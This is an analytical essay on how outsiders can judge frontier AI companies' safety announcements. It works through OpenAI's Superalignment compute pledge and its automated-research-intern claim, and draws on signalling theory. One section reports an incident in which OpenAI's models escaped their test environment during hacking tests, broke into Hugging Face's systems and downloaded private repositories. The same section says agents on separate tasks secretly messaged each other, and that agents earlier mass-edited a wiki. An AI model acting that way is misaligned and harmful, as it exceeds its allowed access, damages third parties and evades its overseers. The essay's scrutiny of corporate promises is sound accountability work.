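# Judging AI Executives' Safety Announcements: New Safety Teams, Public Promises and Formal Governance

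## What AI executives announce about safety and why outsiders rely on it

Executives at the companies that build the most advanced AI models often make public statements about safety. They set up safety teams, promise to let outsiders check their work, and warn about the dangers of their own products. On 3 February 2026, for example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, announced on the social network X that Dylan Scandinaro was the company's new "Head of Preparedness". Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, a rival company. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In the same post, quoted in part in VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*, Altman wrote that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models", which would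 need "commensurate safeguards".

An outsider learns from this that Scandinaro has the job and where he used to work. They may also know that OpenAI advertised the job at $550,000 a year, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. But they can't tell from a compliment and a salary whether Scandinaro could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, how many people would work for him, or whether the job would still exist a year later.

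An announcement like this is a governance signal, an observable statement or act from which outsiders infer how a company will manage the risks of its AI. A delayed model or a resignation can also be a signal, and it may contradict what the chief executive has been saying. Most of the signals that matter come from frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

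### Five kinds of statement

Executives' statements about safety come in roughly five kinds, and some of them reveal much more than others about what a company will do.

Altman warned that it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). He may well be right and sincere, but his warning doesn't require OpenAI to do anything differently.

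A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whether dangerous or not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI could drive advances in AI training methods as early as 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The date makes this forecast easier to check than most warnings, but the word "could" limits that advantage because Pachocki will not have been wrong if 2027 passes without any such advance.

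In a statement of values, an executive says what he or she cares about. In a post on 30 November 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full, Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." It is hard to imagine evidence that could show this to be false.

A commitment is a statement that the company will do a particular thing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without Anthropic editing them. An outsider can look for evidence that the evaluators received this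 access and published their findings.

The last kind is the announcement of a team or office, such as Scandinaro's appointment. These announcements are usually true when they are made, because the company has already hired the person or formed the team. They tend to leave unclear how much power that person or team has.

Real statements often mix several kinds. Altman's post of 30 November also warned that AI systems far beyond our understanding might be beyond our control, and called for limits on how smart AI can get relative to people. Altman described the limits as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, so the call is not a commitment, although it can sound like one. In a blog post published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, than build it in a way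 that surrenders human control over the future. This is worded as a commitment, but OpenAI would be the one judging whether a given model surrendered control, so for now it is closer to a statement of values. The same blog post also commits OpenAI to publishing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and anyone will be able to check whether it does.

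### The Hugging Face incident and what outsiders couldn't see

Many of the promises executives made in the second half of 2026 respond to one event. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), they ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products, but called it a "warning shot" about what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can do.

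The weeks that followed show why outsiders rely so heavily on what companies tell them. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By OpenAI's account, it detected the suspicious activity only on 19 July, so it had not withheld the answer for all five days. Brockman dodged journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

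The public learned only on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report, that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general, traced the first of these signs to May, when a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were sending each other messages. The team didn't grasp what this meant, and nobody outside had the chance to, because more than two months passed before outsiders knew there was a problem. In an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan reported that OpenAI kept quiet about this until researchers found it.

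Besides incidents, companies know other things that outsiders don't, such as what their unreleased models can do, how much money and staff their safety work gets, and how often someone inside has objected to a release. For example, a committee of OpenAI's board has twice formally asked the company to delay a model. The public knows this because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said so under questioning in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the public still doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has anyone dedicated to that oversight. There may be nobody, or OpenAI may just not have mentioned them.

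Even competitors are outsiders in this sense. In their November blog post, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell what Anthropic or Google is doing, the public has little chance of finding out except by reading what those companies choose to publish. Economists who study signalling would advise also asking what the companies would lose by making false claims.

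### Who uses these signals

Legislators use companies' safety announcements to decide whether to write rules or leave safety to the companies. After the July incident, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that by November California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in circulation. Law enforcement officials can also compare the announcements with what companies did. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored the signs of escape despite assuring the public that it tested its models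 under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

Investors have to decide whether to buy a company's shares and at what price, a question that became much bigger in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It isn't clear how much weight investors give to safety statements. In the same days that Pachocki was asking the industry to agree on limits and Meta's Alexandr Wang was warning that progress could outpace our ability to control it, Asianet Newsable reported that small investors on the forum Stocktwits were "extremely bullish" about Anthropic, as they had been since it listed. This is weak evidence, because we can't tell from investors' mood what they took into account, but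 there is no sign that the industry's warnings deterred them.

Customers choose which products to trust with their work and personal information. When OpenAI's head of ethics resigned, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide published *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, which urged ChatGPT users to pay attention. It is unclear whether many users changed their habits as a result.

Job applicants must decide whether to join a company, and employees whether to stay. Employees are better informed than anyone else on this list, so their departures are worth noticing. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left and argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and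 Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Applicants lack this inside knowledge, so they have to rely on accounts from former employees and from the company itself.

Outside researchers use the signals to decide what to test, and whether a company's offer of access is good enough to accept.

### The people and bodies behind the promises

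The chief executive speaks for the company and usually makes the big promises, often in a post or essay under their own name. The people who have to carry out those promises are less well known.

A head of safety runs the teams that study and reduce the risks of a company's models. Johannes Heidecke left this job at OpenAI in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role, and by August OpenAI was calling Saachi Jain its head of safety. OpenAI uses the title "head of preparedness" for the person who leads its work on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Scandinaro held that title for about five months before moving to a narrower role. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI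 denied this to TNW and said that the leaders responsible for each type of risk report to Jain.

A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee the executives on safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and its members are part-time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. The committee can hold back a new model, so its members do more than advise.

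An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that assesses a company's models or safety practices without being part of the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a company, with access to its internal models, records or staff. In November, OpenAI said it would accept them from four organisations.

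### How firmly a promise binds

A company can make the same promise in several forms, and the form determines who can hold the company to it. Outside checking is a useful example because companies have promised it in nearly all of these forms.

The weakest form of announcement is the spoken statement, which here includes posts and essays. In September Altman vowed that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. When the company set out the programme two months later, many safety researchers said it fell far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The researchers complained but had no way to make Altman keep his promise.

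Company policy is somewhat firmer, because it is written down and employees can point to it. The most important of these policies are safety frameworks, which specify what tests, safeguards or delays particular model capabilities trigger. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, provides for third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. But a company can rewrite or neglect its own policy. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, yet Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not updated it for 17 months. By then, OpenAI had said it would update the framework.

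A voluntary pledge to a government adds a second party and sometimes a deadline. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that these commitments add little to what the companies had already promised. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no legal penalty, even though a signature at the White House looks weightier than a company's internal rules.

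For that reason, a board power or a formal agreement is more binding, though it gets less attention. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions in return for allowing it. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Another concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. People other than the chief executive therefore have the power to say no, but how often they can use it depends on what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and OpenAI has not published the contract language that would settle this.

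A statute binds a company most firmly because the state can punish violations, though the company may still have some say over what it has to do. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework, a second, narrower document that it published in May 2026. That document commits OpenAI to less outside checking than the Preparedness Framework does, stating that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from others.

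## Turning an announcement into claims that can be checked

Most people learn of an executive's promise from news reports, which often change it. On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20%" of its computing resources to safety. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported this as "up to 20%", which sets no minimum, so giving 1% would satisfy it.

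The first step in judging an announcement is to find the original post, speech or document and copy the promise word for word, with its date. Saving the whole page also helps, since companies can edit their websites. If the promise appears twice in slightly different words, both versions are worth copying.

The assessor next breaks the promise into answers to eight questions: who acts, what they will deliver, how much, as a share of what, by when, under what conditions, who verifies it, and what happens if they fail. Where the announcement gives no answer, the assessor writes "not stated", because filling the gap with what the executive probably meant could mean testing a promise the executive never made.

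### What each answer reveals

An assessor who knows who is supposed to act knows whom to ask for evidence later. If an executive promises that "the industry" will do something, no single company has to account for it. A company may promise an input, such as staff or money; an activity, such as testing; or a result, such as a model that reliably does what people intend. Inputs are the easiest to count, but a company can spend a great deal on safety research and learn little from it. Results matter more, though people may disagree for years about whether a company has achieved them.

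A percentage means little until the assessor knows what it is a percentage of. A fifth of this year's budget and a fifth of everything a company will spend by 2030 are very different promises, especially if the company is growing quickly. The deadline shows when an outsider could first say the company had failed. If a multi-year promise has no interim dates, the company can answer any early complaint by saying that most of the work comes later.

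When a promise is conditional, it matters who decides whether the conditions are met. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI promised to respond, by slowing or stopping development if necessary, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face incident, so the promise isn't empty. But OpenAI itself judges when the promise applies, as it does with its statement about never surrendering human control.

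If a company names a verifier, outsiders don't have to rely on the company's own account. OpenAI has named one for other kinds of promise. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* in August 2026 that the company's commitments at a data centre in Georgia, which include conserving water and covering energy costs, would undergo an annual independent public audit. The last question is what happens if the company breaks its promise. The answer shows whether the company has given itself a reason to keep its word when that becomes inconvenient.

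### The Superalignment announcement

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment means making AI systems follow human intentions, and the team's job was to solve this problem for superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that it had no way to control such a system, which might lead to human extinction. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, or "compute". Compute was the main thing the plan needed, so a promise to provide it mattered.

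The promise appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening lines OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. Together, the two versions give these answers:

| Question | Answer in the announcement |
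|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI. The new team is its "chief basic research bet", but it expects many teams to contribute. |
| What will it deliver? | Compute for solving superintelligence alignment |
| How much? | 20% |
| As a share of what? | The compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, an amount it did not state |
| By when? | Over four years, so by July 2027, with no yearly schedule |
| Under what conditions? | None stated |
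| Who verifies? | Not stated |
| What follows a failure? | Not stated |

The announcement also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI said that it might not succeed, so this wasn't a commitment. Still, the goal has a better test than the compute promise does. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved, but it named nobody who would need to be convinced that it had kept the compute promise.

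### Twenty per cent of what?

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired afterwards. Many people missed or dropped those words. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In 2026 The Next Web still described the pledge as 20% of the company's compute.

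An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing words matter. Suppose OpenAI had secured an amount of compute S at the start, and has S to use in the first year, 3S in the second, 9S in the third and 27S in the fourth, for a total of 40S. The pledge is 20% of S, or 0.2S, which is 0.5% of the total. Someone who heard that OpenAI would devote 20% of its compute to the problem would expect 8S, forty times the pledge.

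The tripling in this illustration is close to OpenAI's actual growth in the years for which it has published figures. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The actual pledge may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

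The pledge is even harder to interpret because it had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year. The table below applies these readings to the same invented numbers. Reserving a fifth of the original chips every year gives 0.2S in each of the four years, because the same chips can be used again.

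| Reading of the pledge | Share of OpenAI's compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, as a casual reader heard it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of S each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of S each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of S for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

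### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and gave his reasons two days later (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*) and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same day, news outlets confirmed that OpenAI had dissolved the team. About 25 people remained, and OpenAI moved them to other parts of the company. It said it was also redistributing the team's work (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

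Four days after Leike's explanation, Kahn published an article based on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run AI models. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between quarterly compute budgets, but senior staff routinely rejected the team's requests. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

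These sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But there were several of them, they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained of the same shortage under his own name. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the outset. If that person is right, the boardroom fight can't explain OpenAI's failure to supply the team, which began well before it.

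In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

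The two investigations test different readings of the pledge. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is a share of the company's total compute, so it can be compared directly with the casual reader's understanding of the pledge, and it is far below 20%. Kahn's sources were referring to the compute secured by July 2023. If they are right, the team didn't get 20% of that each year either.

It is harder to say whether the team got less than 5% of the July 2023 compute a year. In the illustration, 1–2% of the company's compute at the start is 1–2% of S, well short of 5%. But OpenAI was growing fast. If its compute had already reached 3S when the sources made their estimate, 1–2% of it would be 3–6% of S.

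If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, nothing it did by May 2024 could have broken the pledge. A team that received just 1% of OpenAI's compute in each of the illustration's four years would end up with 0.4S, twice what the narrowest readings require. A share that sounds damning could therefore be consistent with the promise's wording.

Murati's reported remark is more damaging than the percentages because it is evidence of what OpenAI intended. If a senior executive thought the commitment had never been realistic, the company was unlikely to be saving the compute for later. The remark comes from a magazine's account of a private conversation, so it deserves some caution. Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that employees believed it and that OpenAI benefited as a result.

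### How the pledge changed in 2024

In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. They cited the original announcement but left out its qualifier "secured to date".

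Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI avoided the question about the actual percentage by answering yes. The next day Altman wrote on X that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would set aside "at least 20% of the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Dataconomy, 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described this as reaffirming the pledge.

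Several of the eight questions have different answers for Altman's sentence. It replaced superintelligence alignment with "safety efforts", a much broader category, and "20%" with "at least 20%", which is stronger. It also replaced the compute secured by July 2023 with "the computing resources", which might mean the same thing or everything OpenAI owned. It omitted the four-year deadline.

OpenAI can fairly point out that it never promised all the compute to the Superalignment team. In its original announcement, it dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said that many teams would contribute. Leike's team was the main one but not the only one, so its shortage of compute doesn't prove that the company as a whole dedicated less than it promised.

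The original announcement gives less support to the phrase "safety efforts across the entire company". In it, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work added to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that this existing work didn't count towards the 20%. If it does count, OpenAI could keep the promise partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

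To settle the dispute, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much all its teams have since used on superintelligence alignment, so that outsiders could calculate the share. OpenAI can also say until July 2027 that the four years aren't over. The fairest verdict for now is that OpenAI failed to give the team the support that most people, including its own staff, took the announcement to promise, and that outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the literal pledge.

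### The "automated research intern"

OpenAI's target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 had a clear and fairly close deadline. Altman set it in an October 2025 livestream, saying OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by the following September and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). In a post on X, he said that these systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Given these hedges, missing the target would not have meant breaking a promise.

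On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It used "intern" to mean a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

Six months earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks that "would take a person a few days" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). The news site Hvylya, drawing on the same interview, wrote that the system would handle small research problems "by itself". OpenAI's September definition added "well-defined" and "under human direction". These additions don't necessarily lower the standard, because "by itself" was Hvylya's wording and people also direct the work they delegate. But the definition also left out the scale of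 the hardware, which Altman's post had included. OpenAI hadn't fixed a test in advance, so nobody can say whether the standard changed.

Much of OpenAI's published evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

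Success rates come closer to testing the definition. OpenAI reported that they generally rose between January and July, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This fits the phrase "under human direction", but four to eight hours is much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

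Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, specified that OpenAI had met the goal according to its own metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had also set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The claim may still be true. OpenAI explained its methods, included unflattering findings such as the intervention rate, and warned that the usage figures are hard to interpret. Readers can use this material to question the claim, but not to repeat the measurements.

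In October 2025, OpenAI could have made the target much easier to check by choosing a set of research tasks, saying how many the system had to complete and with how much human help, and asking an outside group to do the grading. It can still do this for the March 2028 target, but descriptions of that target already differ. In March 2026, The Decoder described a system that could tackle complex problems independently, in fields from mathematics to economics. In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Anyone who plans to judge the 2028 claim should save both descriptions now, because a system could meet the second long before it meets the first.

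## Weighing what a false or broken promise would cost the company

An executive can make a promise that precisely answers all eight questions and still not intend to keep it. To judge whether the promise is evidence of commitment, an assessor can imagine a committed company, which will protect safety even when this costs it money, and an uncommitted one. If both would make the same promise, hearing it doesn't help the public tell which kind of company made it.

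Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and governments in mind. Cheap talk is a statement that a company can make and later go back on without losing anything. A costly signal is an act or statement that a company without the claimed intention would lose too much by imitating. Most safety announcements fall between the two.

### Why some statements inform and others don't

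*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell which applicants are productive. In Spence's example, productive applicants are worth 2 to the employer and the rest are worth 1. Education doesn't change what anyone is worth, but an amount y costs productive applicants y/2, in money and effort, and costs the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everybody else.

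Reaching y\* therefore raises an applicant's pay by 1. It costs less productive applicants y\*, so they won't bother if y\* is above 1. It costs productive applicants y\*/2, so they will do it if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer is right that educated applicants are better, even though nobody learned anything useful.

If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. So a high cost alone does not make a signal informative. OpenAI advertised a salary of more than half a million dollars a year for its head of preparedness, but a company that wanted only good publicity could pay that as easily as one that wanted the work done.

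In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when lying carries no direct penalty. They showed that the sender will be vague, revealing only the range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

For example, suppose that a model's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that a regulator wants restrictions to match the risk. The company knows the risk and wants restrictions 10 points lighter. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it, but it can trust a choice between "low" and "high". If the company calls any risk below 70 "low" and any risk above 70 "high", the regulator will respond with restrictions of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. At a risk of exactly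 70, the company would want restrictions of 60, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 35 when the risk is below 70 and 85 when the risk is above 70, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted restrictions 25 or more points lighter, no such cutoff would exist, and the regulator could learn nothing from the company's word alone.

A company's statement can therefore be worth listening to even if the company would lose nothing were it false. When an AI company warns its customers about a security flaw in its software, both sides want the customers to fix it. But the company and the public may want very different things when a profitable model might need to be delayed, so a statement on that subject deserves little weight if the company risks nothing by making it.

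Governments have a similar problem when they threaten each other, since a government that won't fight can gain by pretending that it will. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to be believed. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, for instance by making a threat so publicly that people at home would punish any retreat. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing extra if they follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders don't always behave this way and called this a puzzle.

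### How *Decoding Intentions* sorts AI signals

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of costly signal, which Quek (2020) had derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on the sender following through.

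| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
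| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by following through | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments did not test whether people were right to believe the signals.

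Unlike sunk costs, instalment costs fall in the future, so the sender may stop paying them. Quek concluded that when the temptation to stop is serious, the signal must also tie the sender's hands. OpenAI pledged to provide compute for superalignment over time, but the pledge carried no penalty for stopping.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two acts by AI companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a system card, which describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The researchers counted this delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue, and considered it the more successful signal. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this judgement went against the company she helped to oversee.

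By their definition, a costly signal is one for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down, so a public commitment to test models belongs in their tied-hands category only if somebody would penalize the company for breaking it. Otherwise it is cheap talk, however large the audience. Companies can also write exceptions into their commitments. In its April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). There is a case for such a clause, since a company that restrains itself alone may only lose customers to a more careless rival, but it also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards without breaking its word.

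### The separating condition

Spence's result gives a simple rule for AI companies. Suppose that being believed is worth B to a company, in sales, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A signal separates the two types of company when

cost to a committed company < B < cost to an uncommitted company.

In Spence's example, B is the rise in pay, which equals 1, and the two costs are y\*/2 and y\*. If both costs are below B, both companies send the signal and the public learns nothing. If both are above B, neither company sends it, and the committed company has no way to show that it is committed.

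The expected cost of a false promise to an uncommitted company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose being believed is worth $100 million and being exposed as a promise-breaker would cost $400 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss from bluffing is $80 million, which is less than the gain, so an uncommitted company bluffs. At 30%, the expected loss is $120 million, so it stays quiet. A committed company pays little extra in either case because it already planned to do the work. Making a promise easier to check can therefore add as much to its credibility as raising the penalty.

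An uncommitted company might also make the promise and then keep it out of fear. The public would then get what the company promised without learning much about the company's character.

### How far to change one's mind

Few real signals perfectly separate committed companies from uncommitted ones, so it helps to ask how much a given act should change an assessor's opinion. If 100 of 200 companies are committed, an assessor who has seen no evidence about a particular company should put the chance that it is committed at 50%.

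Suppose that 90 of the committed companies and 70 of the uncommitted ones announce a safety team. Of the 160 companies that announce one, 90 are committed, or 56%, so the announcement raises the assessor's belief by only six percentage points. If instead 50 of the committed companies and five of the uncommitted ones take a more expensive step, 50 of the 55 companies that take it are committed, or 91%.

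This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table also shows the results for an assessor who starts out more sceptical, and for a company that does not take the step.

| Act | Belief after the act, starting from 50% | Belief after the act, starting from 20% | Belief if the company doesn't act, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing a team (90% against 70%) | 56% | 24% | 25% |
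| The more expensive step (50% against 5%) | 91% | 71% | 34% |

Whether a company is committed to safety is easier to judge when it has no safety team than when it has one. Nearly every committed company has a team, so a company without one is probably not committed, but a company with one could easily be either.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The important figure is the ratio between the two rates, which is 9 to 7 for the team and 10 to 1 for the expensive step. An assessor who can't say why an uncommitted company would hesitate should assume a ratio close to 1.

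Repeated announcements can mislead people. If a company announced five teams, and people counted each announcement as fresh evidence at 9 to 7, their belief would rise from 50% to 78%. But a company that announces one team for publicity will probably announce the next for the same reason, so the later announcements add very little.

### Naming a team and publishing a bad result

Two questions help an assessor to guess the ratio for a real act: what did the company give up, and who could see it?

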